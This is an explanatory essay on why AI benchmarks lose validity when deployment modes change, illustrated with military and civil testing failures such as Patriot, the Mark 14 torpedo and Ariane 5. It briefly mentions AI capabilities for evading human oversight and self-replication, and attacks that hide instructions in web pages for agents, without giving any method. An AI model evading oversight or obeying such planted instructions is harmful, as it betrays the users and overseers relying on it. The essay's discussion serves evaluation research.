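# Keeping AI benchmarks current when the way AI is used changes faster than the tests

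## What a benchmark measures and why a new use can make it out of date

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, used to compare AI systems or to judge a single one. A typical example is MMLU, a multiple-choice exam from 2020 in subjects from law to virology, where a model's score is the percentage of questions it gets right. Companies publish benchmark scores when they release a model, and buyers look at them when they choose one. Regulators rely on them too, and *Deprecating Benchmarks* (San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues, 2025) gives the European Union's AI Act as the main example.

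Every benchmark is built around a particular way of using the system. MMLU, for example, is built around a person asking one self-contained question and reading one answer. Other uses need a harness, which is the software around a model that gives it tools, manages its context (the text the model has to work from at a given moment) and runs it through a task. An agent is a model that works in a loop inside a harness, taking an action, looking at the result and choosing the next action. A deployment mode is a way of using an AI system, defined by the tools, the permissions, the length of the run, the memory, the number of agents and the human supervision. Answering questions in a chat window and working unattended on a company's code are two deployment modes, and there is no general reason to expect the same model to fail equally often in both.

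The test-use gap is how much a test's results differ from what happens in actual use because the two settings differ. A benchmark's gap can start small and become large even if its tasks stay the same.

### Validity belongs to the reading of a score

Validity is the degree to which evidence supports a stated interpretation of a score for a stated use. The idea comes from educational and psychological testing. In *Validity of Psychological Assessment*, Messick (1995) argued that validity is a property of the meaning people give to test scores, not of the test itself. Scores depend on the test items, who responds to them and the context. Whether a meaning that holds in one setting also holds in another is an empirical question that is never fully settled, which is why Messick called validity "an evolving property".

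Kane (2013), in *Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores*, turned this into a procedure. The evaluator writes out the claim someone wants to base on the score, lists the inferences and assumptions that lead from the test responses to that claim, and checks whether each is plausible. Kane adds that more ambitious claims need more support, and that evidence for an interpretation of a score is not by itself evidence for a use that rests on that interpretation.

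If a model solves 85% of a set of short programming puzzles, one reader may conclude that it would solve about 85% of similar puzzles, another that it will write decent functions when a programmer asks for them, and a third that a firm can leave it alone with a large codebase for an afternoon. The third conclusion needs evidence that the puzzles cannot supply. *The Benchmarking Epistemology* (2025), which applies Kane's scheme to machine learning, therefore begins by specifying the intended inference. The most modest inference is from a model's measured error on a benchmark to its expected error on that same benchmark, and any conclusion about use requires further inferences.

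*Designing Benchmarks for Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that a grader may check only whether a script runs or whether a figure is correct, in which case the score is no evidence about the rest of the work. Benchmark developers also often don't write down the claim that a score is meant to support. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) criticizes documentation that leaves the construct, meaning the trait the test is supposed to measure, implicit. It is hard to notice that a claim no longer holds if nobody wrote it down.

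### Saturation, contamination and change of use

Benchmarks age in three ways, and an evaluator needs different evidence to detect each.

A benchmark is saturated when the leading systems score so close to its ceiling that it no longer separates them. This can happen quickly. According to Transformer's January 2025 newsletter article *The way we evaluate AI model safety might be about to break*, models reached human-level performance on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, within a year of its release in 2023. MMLU is also saturated. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) records several frontier models above 90 and notes that the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 no longer report a score on it. Developers may also drop a benchmark for other reasons, such as cost. Saturation does not necessarily mean that models have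 mastered the subject. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), which found more saturation in older benchmarks, interprets it mostly as a loss of separation among the top models.

Contamination is the presence of test items or their answers in a model's training data. Messick described the human version long before and called it construct-irrelevant easiness. In his example, a pupil already knows the passage in a reading test and so scores too high.

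A change of use differs from both because the test itself can still work as designed. San Joaquin and colleagues call this problem "invalidated assumptions" and list it among their reasons for retiring a benchmark. Their example is the Needle-in-a-Haystack test, in which the tester hides one fact in a long text and asks the model to find it. Many real applications that retrieve documents for a model need it to find several pieces of information and reason over them. Even if a developer kept the hidden facts secret and models' scores still ranged from 40% to 90%, the results would be poor evidence about those applications. Messick calls this defect construct underrepresentation, which means that the test is too narrow for what people want to conclude from it. In this case, the test becomes too narrow after publication because people start using models differently.

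A change in how people use AI is easy to miss because it doesn't show up in a benchmark's own data. Evaluators can see saturation in the scores. Contamination is harder to find, but they can look for it by comparing results on old items with results on new ones. To detect a change of use, they have to look at what people are doing with AI outside the test. A benchmark can therefore be out of date even if scores still have room to rise, the answers are secret and the ranking of models is stable.

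Low scores also go out of date, and the consequences may be worse. Transformer reported that AI companies had implicitly justified releases by poor results on tests of dangerous abilities. But a poor result in one harness is weak evidence of how a model will perform in another. The standard example comes from SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports from the code-hosting site GitHub. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) recounts how the developers of SWE-agent substantially raised results on it by redesigning the interface between agent and computer, without changing the underlying model. A model that can't do a task when an evaluator tests it in a chat window may be able to do it once users supply the tools.

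### How use changed between 2022 and 2026

The main deployment modes arrived in quick succession, and each broke an assumption that earlier tests had made with good reason.

Chat became a mass product when OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Each question in an exam-style benchmark was complete and stood alone, but in a conversation people supply the problem in pieces, change their minds and refer back to something from ten messages earlier.

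Tool use followed in March 2023, when OpenAI announced plugins that let ChatGPT search the web and call outside services. Earlier tests had treated a model's output as text to be marked right or wrong, with no effect on the world. A model that can make bookings, send messages or delete files also has to be tested on its actions, because it can take a harmful action and still give a correct final message.

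Coding agents changed what benchmarks measure. Cognition presented Devin in March 2024, and Anthropic released Claude Code in February 2025. Both read and edit files, run programs and try again. Guo and colleagues define an agent as a model plus a harness and argue that performance belongs to the pair, whereas scores were previously assumed to describe the model. In *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation*, El Filali and Bedar (2026) argue that testers are therefore also measuring prompt formats, settings and the execution environment, and that a failure may come from a broken harness. Testers also now grade an agent's trajectory, which is the full sequence of its steps, tool calls and results in one run, rather than just its answer.

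Runs lasting hours became common during 2025 and 2026, and longer ones have begun to appear. In *How can we best evaluate agentic AI?*, a summary of an October 2025 workshop, Tabassi, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) found that most benchmarks covered minutes to hours, while participants expected agents to operate autonomously for a week at a time within a few years. Benchmarks usually assume a clean start and reset everything between tasks, but an agent on a long run inherits the results of its earlier steps, including its mistakes. If each step had a 1% chance of an unrecoverable error, independently of the others, a run of 10 steps would succeed about 90% of the time and a run of 500 steps less than 1% of the time. This is a simplification because real agents recover from many errors, but it shows why short tests are a poor guide to long runs. OpenAI has encountered failures during long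 runs of one of its own models.

Systems of many agents have a longer history in research than in products; the earliest survey of them in Guo and colleagues' overview of the field dates from February 2024. Agents that divide up work, or that belong to different owners with partly competing aims, can produce outcomes that no agent produces alone. Benchmarks built on the assumption that testing one agent at a time is enough can miss these outcomes. Tabassi and colleagues list the evaluation of such groups as an open research problem.

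None of these modes replaced the ones before it. People still ask chatbots single questions, so old benchmarks remain partly relevant. But the share of total use they represent changes, and a formula can express that share.

### A formula for the gap

For each deployment mode, let *u* be its share of actual use and *t* its share of the test. Let *f* be the system's failure rate in that mode in use, and *g* its failure rate in that mode as tested. The overall failure rate in use is the sum of *uf* over all modes, and the test reports the sum of *tg*. The gap is the difference between these, and a little algebra splits it in two:

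gap = Σ (*u* − *t*)*g* + Σ *u*(*f* − *g*)

The left-hand sum is the part that comes from the mix. It grows when people shift towards modes in which the system fails often and which the test samples too lightly. An evaluator can shrink it by reweighting results that already exist. The right-hand sum is the part that comes from unrealistic testing within a mode: simulated users who are too patient, tidy files, tools that always respond. Reweighting does nothing for that; the tasks or the harness have to change. (Demographers use the same arithmetic to divide a difference between two countries' death rates into a part due to age structure and a part due to mortality at each age.)

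In a hypothetical example, a test consists of 80% chat and 20% short tool use. Users have since moved a fifth of their activity to long runs, which the test doesn't include.

| Mode | *u* | *t* | *f* | *g* | (*u* − *t*)*g* | *u*(*f* − *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0.20 | −0.06 | 0.00 |
| Short tool use | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.40 | +0.04 | +0.03 |
| Long runs | 0.20 | 0 | 0.70 | none | no value | no value |

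The system fails 24% of the time on the test, for a score of 76, and 39% of the time in use. Long runs account for 14 of the 15 percentage points of difference (*uf* = 0.20 × 0.70 = 0.14).

The cell in the last row is empty because a failure rate is the number of failures divided by the number of attempts, and there were no attempts. A zero there would imply that the system had passed. Any number used for *g* cancels when the two terms are added, so it doesn't change the total, but it does make the split between mix and realism arbitrary. The untested mode is therefore best kept on its own line. Its share of use still limits the overall failure rate, which in this example could be anywhere from 25% to 45% until *f* is known for long runs.

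Suppose a rival system fails slightly more often than the first in chat (25%), does equally well with tools, and fails less often on long runs (40%). It scores 72 on the test and so ranks below the first system, but in actual use it succeeds 64.5% of the time, against 61% for the first. A buyer who follows the benchmark would pick the worse system, even though the benchmark has plenty of headroom, no leaked answers and a clear winner.

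Untested areas are not rare. *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) cites an analysis that compared 194,955 benchmark questions with the capabilities that matter under the EU's AI Act. Hallucination accounted for 61.6% of the relevant coverage, while self-replication, autonomous AI development and evading human oversight had none. These gaps are in capabilities rather than deployment modes, but a missing deployment mode *g* has the same cause.

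The formula is an identity, so it cannot forecast anything by itself. It also counts all failures equally, from a wrong date in a chat to a deleted database, unless the evaluator weights them by severity. The value of *u* depends on the unit of counting, because an overnight run counts as one session but may involve more computation than a thousand short questions.

### Why new tests arrive late

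Evaluators do not always add tasks for a new mode of use, partly because writing tasks takes a lot of work. A good task has to resemble real work, be possible to grade reliably and be hard enough to stay useful as models improve. El Filali and Bedar suggest that the best models should initially score between 0.1% and 10%, and consider a benchmark useless from the start if the top model already scores 80%. To test an agent, somebody also has to build the files, accounts and mock services that make up its environment.

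Human baselines, which show how well people do on the same tasks, become more expensive as tasks get longer. A baseline for 100 eight-hour tasks, with three people per task, takes 2,400 hours, which is more than a year of full-time work for one person. If each task took a 40-hour week, the baseline would take 12,000 hours.

The next step is validation, which starts with checking whether experts agree on the right answers. *Between Rigor and Reality* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports interviews with five developers of AI safety benchmarks. One, who worked on mental health, described repeated training sessions, group discussions and several rounds of annotation, because even clinicians struggled to agree on what counts as harm. Some developers did not know whether or how their benchmark was being used. Those in industry based their own decisions on adversarial testing, user logs and user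 feedback rather than published benchmarks. Five people recruited through social media and the researchers' own networks cannot represent the whole field, but their account is consistent with benchmark development being slow, careful work done with little information from the users whose habits the benchmarks are meant to track.

The last obstacle to updating a benchmark is the wish for comparable scores. A score of 76 means more when it can be compared with last year's 70, and that comparison is lost when the tasks change. *Benchmark Health Index* (2026) notes that refreshing the task pool reduces the risk of contamination but costs money and makes comparison over time harder. Self-interest also discourages updates. As San Joaquin and colleagues observe, a new test can disrupt a leaderboard and invalidate earlier claims, and a company has little reason to abandon a benchmark on which its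 model looks best.

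## Military tests that missed a new use

Armed forces have tested equipment for much longer than anyone has tested AI, and some of their worst surprises came from equipment that had been tested for a different use. Military testers distinguish developmental tests, in which engineers check a system against its specification, from operational tests, in which ordinary users try it under the conditions in which they will use it. *Cuts to DOT&E Weapons Testing Put Troops at Risk*, a fact sheet from the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight (POGO), explains that operational testing is meant to find out whether a weapon will be useful in combat, not just whether it meets technical specifications. A specification includes guesses about future use, so a system can meet all of it and still fail when the use changes.

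### Patriot at Dhahran

On 25 February 1991, during the Gulf War, an Iraqi Scud missile hit an army barracks at Dhahran in Saudi Arabia and killed 28 American soldiers. A Patriot battery, which tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and launches interceptors at them, was protecting the air base there but did not fire at the Scud. *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), a report by GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, traced the failure to a loss of precision in the system's time calculations.

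The Army designed the Patriot for Europe, to shoot down Soviet aircraft and cruise missiles flying at up to about Mach 2. It expected crews to move often to avoid detection and to run the system for only a few hours in one place. In Saudi Arabia and Israel, crews defended fixed sites against Scuds, which fly at about Mach 5, and they left the system on. The Dhahran battery had been running for more than 100 hours.

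Once the radar has detected something that looks like a Scud, the computer predicts where it will appear next and searches only a region around that point, the range gate. The prediction depends on the missile's speed and on the time. The Patriot counted time in whole tenths of a second from start-up, then converted the count into seconds in registers 24 bits long. One tenth has no exact binary form, just as one third has no exact decimal form, so some of it is lost. Cutting it off after 23 binary places loses 0.8/2²³ of a second, or about 9.537 × 10⁻⁸ seconds, per tick. This reproduces the errors that GAO lists:

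- 8 hours = 288,000 ticks, and 288,000 × 9.537 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.0275 seconds
- 100 hours = 3,600,000 ticks, and 3,600,000 × 9.537 × 10⁻⁸ = 0.3433 seconds

An error of a third of a second matters when the target travels about two kilometres per second. The table gives GAO's figures for the error and the shift in metres. The last column scales up the 20% shift that Israeli crews recorded after 8 hours.

| Hours running | Clock error (seconds) | Shift of range gate (metres) | Shift as share of gate |
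|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0034 | 7 | 2.5% |
| 8 | 0.0275 | 55 | 20% |
| 20 | 0.0687 | 137 | 50% |
| 100 | 0.3433 | 687 | 250% |

(The distances imply a speed of about 2,000 metres per second. At the 3,750 miles per hour that GAO gives elsewhere for a Scud, the shifts would be about 46 metres at 8 hours and 575 metres at 100.)

Patriot officials said that the system stops tracking a Scud when the shift reaches 50%, after about 20 hours of running. The system would therefore have passed a shorter trial, and repeating the trial would not have exposed the fault, because each restart reset the clock to zero. A thousand four-hour trials would have totalled 4,000 hours of testing without the shift ever exceeding 10%. Slower targets also made the fault harder to detect. An aircraft at Mach 2 flies at about a third of a Scud's speed, so a four-hour run against aircraft would have produced a shift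 of about 9 metres, one seventy-fifth of the shift at Dhahran.

The Army had a warning on 11 February, two weeks before the attack, when the project office received data from Israeli Patriots. Israeli commanders used data recorders on their systems, but US commanders had decided against them for fear that they would shut the system down. Officials thought the Israeli experience was atypical because they assumed that other users did not run the system for 8 hours or more at a time. They still corrected the software and released the new version on 16 February, but they did not use the data to calculate when the system would become useless. A 20% shift after 8 hours implied a 50% shift after 20 hours. On 21 February they told users that "very long run times" could cause a shift, without giving a number of hours. Restarting the system took 60 to 90 seconds and would have removed the error. The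 corrected software reached Dhahran on 26 February, the day after the attack.

The project office knew about the fault and had a remedy, but it did not know how long the batteries were staying on, which it could have learned by asking. The Army later ran an endurance test to check whether long run times caused other problems.

### The Mark 14 torpedo

The Mark 14 was an American submarine torpedo of the Second World War. Its magnetic exploder was supposed to set off the warhead as the torpedo passed beneath a ship. Torpedoes were scarce, and according to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, the US Navy never fired a production torpedo at a real target in its prewar tests. It fired exercise torpedoes instead, with an upward-looking camera in place of the magnetic sensor. These passed under the target ships as intended, and the Navy considered the tests a success.

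But a torpedo that runs ten feet too deep also passes under the ship, so the Navy was counting one of the weapon's main faults as a success. The tests also couldn't show whether the exploder worked, because the camera had replaced it. In combat, torpedoes ran too far beneath the hull for the exploder to operate correctly.

According to the Naval Submarine League, the failure of the magnetic exploder also masked both the deep running and a separate defect that produced duds, prolonging the search for solutions. As a hypothetical example, if three independent faults each ruined half of all shots, one shot in eight would succeed. Repairing one fault would raise that to one in four, but a crew that still saw most of its torpedoes fail might conclude that the repair was useless.

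Rear Admiral Charles Lockwood, who commanded the submarines in the Southwest Pacific, tested whether their torpedoes ran too deep without specific approval from the Bureau of Ordnance, the Navy's weapons department. On 20 June 1942 his crews fired at a fishing net from 850 yards in Frenchman's Bay, near Albany in Western Australia. World War II Database's *20 Jun 1942* records that a torpedo from USS Skipjack, set to run at 10 feet, went through the net at 25. According to the Naval Historical Society of Australia, the tests found an average error of 11 feet, but the Bureau rejected them and suggested that Lockwood save his torpedoes. He repeated the trial on 18 July with USS Saury, which fired four or five torpedoes, depending on the source, and they also ran deep. The Bureau held its own tests on 1 August, found an error of 10 feet and then redesigned the depth mechanism.

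The Bureau had earlier hints. In January 1942 it acknowledged that an older torpedo, the Mark 10, ran four feet too deep. According to Weapons and Warfare, a history blog and so a weaker source, tests of the Mark 14 in October 1941 had suggested the same error, but nobody told the submarine commands at the time.

The net was cheap and measured depth directly. It could not have revealed the exploder's faults, because the submarines fired torpedoes with exercise heads at it. A realistic trial of the whole weapon would have shown that something was wrong but not necessarily what, so the Navy needed both kinds of test.

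### The Butt Report

Early in the Second World War, the Royal Air Force relied heavily on its crews' own accounts to judge its bombing. This is reasonable if crews can see where they are, but after heavy losses in daylight, British bombers flew mostly at night, over blacked-out country and often through cloud.

In 1941 David Bensusan-Butt, a civil servant in the War Cabinet Secretariat, compared the crews' claims with 633 photographs from night raids in June and July. His report, first circulated on 18 August, found that only one in three of the aircraft listed as having attacked their target had come within five miles of it. This was a generous standard, since a circle with a five-mile radius covers almost 80 square miles. The figure excludes aircraft that did not claim to have attacked, so the proportion for all the bombers sent out must have been lower.

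| Conditions | Share of listed attackers within five miles |
|---|---|
| All targets | 1 in 3 |
| French ports | 2 in 3 |
| Germany | 1 in 4 |
| The Ruhr | 1 in 10 |
| Full moon | 2 in 5 |
| New moon | 1 in 15 |

The breakdown by target is more useful than the average, because the average depends on the mix of targets. If a force split its attacks evenly between French ports and the Ruhr, about 38% would come within five miles of the target. If commanders then sent every aircraft to the Ruhr, the figure would fall to 10% without any change in the crews' skill. That drop is the part of the test-use gap that comes from a change in the mix of uses.

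Crews' reports could be wrong even when they were honest. A navigator who was lost usually did not know it, so he would bomb the wrong place and report that he had bombed the right one. Collecting more crew reports could not correct this, because the same error that misplaced the bombs also made the report wrong. Photographs were useful because they did not depend on what the navigator believed.

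The sample covers two summer months and includes only aircraft that brought back photographs, which may not have been typical. The results shocked many readers, although people in the RAF who knew how hard it was to navigate at night were less surprised. In 1942, Bomber Command introduced Gee, a radio aid that let navigators fix their position using signals from ground stations.

### A car-crash dummy under a blast

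In the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan, the instrument itself, a crash-test dummy, was wrong for the new use. To find out whether a vehicle protects its crew, testers put dummies with sensors inside it and convert the readings into a risk of injury. The most common such dummy in the United States is the Hybrid III, which General Motors created in 1976. According to *Critical Review of Anthropomorphic Test Device Anthropometry and Body Mass Distribution* (Rhodes and McEntire, 2026), the Hybrid III was designed for frontal impacts, and car makers use it to show that they comply with federal safety standards.

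A bomb under a vehicle throws the occupants upwards. Hutchison (2022), in *Army injury assessment tool receives stamp of accreditation*, calls such blasts the largest cause of injury for US troops in those two wars. The Army was using the Hybrid III dummy for these tests as well. DoD Blast Injury Research's *The WIAMan Project* describes both the dummy and the criteria for interpreting its readings as inadequate for blasts from below. Computer simulations had the same problem because engineers modelled the same dummy and applied the same criteria, so agreement between a simulation and a physical test was weaker evidence than it seemed.

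The Pentagon's operational test office recognized the gap and in 2010 sponsored a replacement, the Warrior Injury Assessment Manikin, or WIAMan. The project first had to find out how human bodies respond to a sudden upward force, so it could not simply strengthen the old dummy. Researchers at nine universities tested human cadavers and measured the range of responses in the leg, spine and pelvis. These ranges became design requirements for the dummy, and engineers tested its parts under the same conditions as the cadavers to see whether the responses matched. Further tests would establish how much force causes each injury. The project also compared its results with injuries from the field to check that the laboratory tests produced the same kinds of damage.

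By 2015 the researchers had finished 14 series of response tests and had six more in progress. The first four dummies of the new generation arrived in fiscal year 2017, according to DoD Blast Injury Research's *U.S. Army Accepts Delivery of Four Next Generation Test Manikins*. The Army accredited the dummy's software, which turns its readings into injury predictions, for use in live-fire tests in February 2022, about twelve years after the project began and after US troops had left Afghanistan.

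Rhodes and McEntire list WIAMan only in the size of a medium man, so it does not represent small women or large men. They add that soldiers and their equipment have become heavier since the Army's standards for helicopter seats appeared in the 1980s. If there are no recommended injury thresholds for a particular use, they advise using a dummy's readings only for comparisons. An old dummy may then still help to choose between two vehicles, but its readings cannot give the probability that a soldier will break a leg. Even the comparison assumes that the dummy's errors are similar in both vehicles.

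### Guided shells under jamming

Excalibur is an American artillery shell that uses GPS to steer itself to a set of coordinates. The Japan Times (2024) reported on two confidential Ukrainian studies of Excalibur and the Ground Launched Small Diameter Bomb. Both weapons worked well when they first reached the battlefield but became less accurate as Russian forces adapted. Two artillery commanders said the Ukrainian military had stopped using them.

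The best public figures come from a Washington Post story that the Sun Journal carried. A Ukrainian assessment based on direct visual observation found that the share of Excalibur shells hitting their targets fell from more than 50% in early 2023 to below 10% over the next several months. Crews would have gone from needing about two shells per hit to more than ten. The assessment attributed the drop to GPS jamming. The drop is probably real, but its size is uncertain because, as the assessment noted, crews fired far fewer shells in the later months and observers did not see where many of them landed.

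Jamming may not explain all of the drop in Excalibur's hit rate. Kyiv Post pointed out that crews sometimes skipped preparatory steps to fire faster, which could have added considerably to the misses. Other countries' guided munitions also became less effective, including some that do not use GPS, and nobody has explained why. The press accounts also do not describe how much jamming the original American trials included. The case still shows that a hit rate can be accurate when measured and badly wrong within a year, even if the shell has not changed. Small drones are open to similar interference because they depend on radio links and often on satellite navigation, but the evidence on Excalibur is better.

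Test ranges have begun to change, though the clearest example concerns defence against drones. Defense Daily's *Army Establishes Dedicated Counter-Drone Testing Lanes At Yuma* reports that the Army has set aside permanent, heavily instrumented lanes at its proving ground in Arizona. Companies can test counter-drone systems there more often and see why they fail. A permanent range is better suited to a changing threat than a single acceptance trial, but testing counter-drone systems does not show how well a GPS-guided shell flies under jamming.

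### Operational testing in US law

The Bureau of Ordnance both developed the Mark 14 and judged complaints about it. Congress tried to separate these roles in 1983 by creating the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E). According to a letter from the Office of Senator Elizabeth Warren (2026), the Senate approved the office by 91 votes to 5, after scandals over the M16 rifle's malfunctions in Vietnam and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun's test failures. Under section 139 of Title 10, the part of US law that governs the armed forces, the director reports to the Secretary of Defense and to Congress rather than to the people developing a weapon. The office approves operational test plans, and according to HigherGov, a site that compiles government budget information, major programmes cannot move beyond a small initial production run until the office has completed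 its evaluation.

Congress made live-fire testing mandatory in the defence authorization act for fiscal year 1987. Testers fire at a combat-equipped vehicle, ship or aircraft with munitions that an enemy is likely to use, to find out whether it and its crew would survive. Trials with ordinary users cannot safely answer that question. Testers also check whether American munitions do the damage they should. DOT&E oversees this work too, which is how it noticed the problem with the crash dummy.

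In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered cuts to the office. Bloomberg Government's *Hegseth Cuts Staff at Pentagon’s Independent Test Office* (2025) reported his argument that redundant and non-essential functions at the office slowed the delivery of weapons, and that the cuts would save $300 million a year. Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026) puts the reductions at about 74% of the staff and nearly 80% of the budget.

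Staff numbers differ between accounts of the same audit. The table in GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) adds up to 89 authorized civilian positions in May 2025, 30 in June 2025 and 45 in January 2026. Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) gives the starting figure as 126 positions, 106 of them filled, and Warren's letter also uses 126. The table may leave out some positions. Either way, the office lost most of its civilian positions and had regained some by January.

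GAO also found that the office oversaw 173 programmes in 2025, down from 265 in 2024. The cuts did not cause all of this fall, since some programmes had ended or merged. GAO credits the reorganization with streamlining some processes, but the remaining officers told its auditors that they had more programmes to oversee, programmes outside their expertise, or both. Breaking Defense lists electronic warfare, which includes jamming, among the gaps. The officers also feared that the military services could avoid some operational and live-fire testing by using a faster route for buying weapons. According to Warren's letter, which cites GAO, the office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 programmes on that route in February 2026.

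In DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026), the acting director maintained that the office had continued to ensure adequate testing. But on 30 July 2026, the Pentagon restricted access to 25 years of the office's unclassified annual reports. The Pentagon argued that adversaries could use AI to combine the published details into profiles of American vulnerabilities, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon removes decades of weapon test reports from public view* (2026). Warren and Representative Donald Norcross, both Democrats, asked for the reports to be restored and called the cuts reckless. Their letter is partisan, but GAO's audit supports its central claim that the office has less capacity to oversee tests. The law requires independent testing, but that requirement has little effect if nobody has the time or knowledge to do it.

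### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it fails

The closest parallel is that testers in both fields use substitutes for real things. The Navy learned little about its exploder because it tested with a camera in its place, and an evaluator who gives an agent mock tools likewise learns little about how the real ones fail. Bomber crews' reports resemble an agent's statement that it has finished a task. If the agent has misunderstood the state of a codebase, its summary will probably repeat the mistake, so the evaluator has to inspect the files.

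The Patriot missile system's failure is a warning about long runs, but AI agents fail differently. Patriot's clock error grew linearly with running time, so one measurement at 8 hours was enough to predict the failure at 20 hours. Agents recover from some of their errors, which makes extrapolating from short runs less reliable and gives evaluators more reason to carry out some long ones.

War also involves an adversary. Russian forces wanted Excalibur to miss, whereas most people switch from chat to agents because agents are useful, and evaluators can study records of how they use them. The military experience applies more directly to attacks on AI systems, such as hiding instructions in a web page that an agent will read. A failure rate measured before attackers adapted is likely to be too low.

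Military hardware changes slowly. Accredited software for the new crash dummy came about twelve years after the decision to replace the old one, and Patriot's corrected software took ten days to reach Dhahran. An AI company can send a fix to all its users within hours, but its product also changes faster than a weapon. Lockwood could repeat his June test in July on the same design of torpedo, while an AI product may have a new model, a new harness and wider permissions by the time an evaluator finishes testing the old version.

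Finally, the Navy had few torpedoes to spare, but an evaluator can run an AI system thousands of times (long runs are still expensive). More runs reduce random error, but they don't show what happens under a condition that every run leaves out. Because AI companies can copy a model at almost no cost, a company that turns on a new feature can put all its users into an untested deployment mode on the same day. In 1991, by contrast, the clock error endangered only the sites where a Patriot battery had stayed on for too long.

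## Civil tests that fell behind and how some were repaired

Civil equipment rarely faces an enemy, but tests of it have gone out of date in much the same way. In two of the cases below, a disaster revealed the problem. In the other two, people found it in records of ordinary use and changed the test.

### Ariane 5 flight 501

The European rocket Ariane 5 broke up on its first flight, on 4 June 1996, less than 40 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), the inquiry board's report, traced the loss to software in the inertial reference system, which measures a rocket's orientation and movement. Practically the same system had worked well on Ariane 4.

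The fault lay in a routine that aligns the unit before launch and has no purpose after lift-off. On Ariane 4, engineers let the routine keep running into the flight so that a launch team could restart the countdown quickly after a late hold, instead of waiting 45 minutes or more for a new alignment. A team had used this feature once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the two rockets would share software.

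One step in the routine converts a number called the horizontal bias into a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. The horizontal bias depends on the rocket's horizontal velocity, and Ariane 5 built up horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4. About 30 seconds after lift-off the number went over the limit, with these results:

1. The backup unit detected an error and shut down its processor, as its specification required.
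2. The active unit, which ran the same software, did the same about 0.05 seconds later.
3. The active unit sent out diagnostic data, which the main computer read as flight data.
4. The main computer swung the engine nozzles to correct a deviation that had not occurred, and the rocket turned so sharply that it broke up.

A backup protects against random faults, such as a broken component. It gave no protection here because both units had the same design error.

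Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause this kind of error and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to limit the computer's workload and partly because they believed these variables were physically limited or had a large safety margin. That reasoning did not hold for the horizontal bias on Ariane 5's trajectory. Suppose the bias had peaked at a quarter of its limit on Ariane 4, which would have looked very safe. If it grew in proportion to horizontal velocity, it would have reached 125% of the limit on Ariane 5.

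The unit had passed rigorous environmental tests, some harsher than Ariane 5 required. But nobody had tested it with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, because the project partners had agreed to leave the trajectory out of its specification. The project could also have found the fault when it simulated complete flights. It originally planned to include the real units in those simulations, but in 1992 it decided to replace them with software models. The models took the place of the part that later failed, as the camera had in the Navy's exercise torpedoes. The project's reasons for the change included the limited precision of the test signals and the belief that the units were already fully qualified. Lions's board accepted the reasons as technically valid but saw a definite risk in relying on the unit's separate tests and its record on Ariane 4.

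The supplier could have run the missing test by putting the unit on a turntable and feeding it simulated acceleration signals for the predicted flight. The board concluded that this would have exposed the fault. After the accident, investigators ran the software with the real trajectory and reproduced the failure.

The board recommended putting trajectory data into specifications and test requirements, and using as much real equipment as possible in simulations. It also wanted every mission-critical device to come with its limits declared. For this unit, one line stating the highest horizontal velocity the software could handle might have been enough, since anyone planning the new trajectory could have checked the plan against it.

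### The stress test for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac buy and guarantee American home loans, and by June 2008 they held or guaranteed about $5.2 trillion of mortgage debt. Their regulator, the Office of Federal Housing Enterprise Oversight (OFHEO), ran a quarterly stress test of whether they had enough capital to survive ten years of bad conditions. On their reported figures, both companies passed in all 24 quarters from 2002 to mid-2008. In September 2008 the government declared them insolvent, and they eventually received $187.5 billion from the Treasury.

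In *The Failure of Supervisory Stress Testing*, Frame, Gerardi and Willen rebuilt the part of the test that covered 30-year fixed-rate mortgages, which made up about 75% of the companies' business. OFHEO had estimated its model from loans made between 1979 and 1997 and never re-estimated it while the rule was in force.

The parameters that changed most concerned the borrower's stake in the home. One set covered the loan-to-value ratio, which is the size of the loan relative to the value of the home when the borrower takes it out. The other covered the probability of negative equity, meaning that the borrower owes more than the home is now worth. OFHEO's published coefficient was 0.233 for loans above 90% of the home's value and −1.150 for loans of up to 60%. In this type of model, a difference between coefficients becomes a ratio of risks through the exponential function:

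e^(0.233 − (−1.150)) = e^1.383 ≈ 4.0

A loan in the riskier group was therefore about four times as likely to default, other things being equal. (Strictly, this is a ratio of odds, which is close to the ratio of probabilities when defaults are rare.) When Frame and colleagues re-estimated the model with data from 2001 to 2008, the odds ratio was 16.

They gave the default model the actual path of house prices and interest rates, to separate its errors from errors in predicting the economy. The model still predicted that about 0.5% of loans would default within two years, but the actual rate was about 2.0% at the end of 2007 and 2.5% in 2008. Re-estimating the model every quarter from the latest seven years of data cut the errors after 2006 by about half. Adding more variables, mainly local unemployment and county-level house prices, reduced them further.

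Credit scores and loan documentation added little. These loans changed only modestly, although people often blame the crisis on new and riskier kinds of mortgage. The credit score at the 10th percentile of new loans fell from 650 in 1999 to 625 in 2007. House prices and default rates changed more. Falling prices pushed existing loans into riskier categories, and borrowers in those categories defaulted more often than the old parameters implied.

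The next table shows what each version of the model would have implied under OFHEO's stress scenario. The law required capital of at least 0.45% for guaranteed loans.

| Version of the model | When expected losses passed 0.45% | Expected losses at the time of the rescue |
|---|---|---|
| OFHEO's original parameters | Third quarter of 2008 | 0.51% |
| Re-estimated every quarter | Fourth quarter of 2007 | 1.70% |
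| Re-estimated, with added variables | Near the end of 2007 | About 3.70% |

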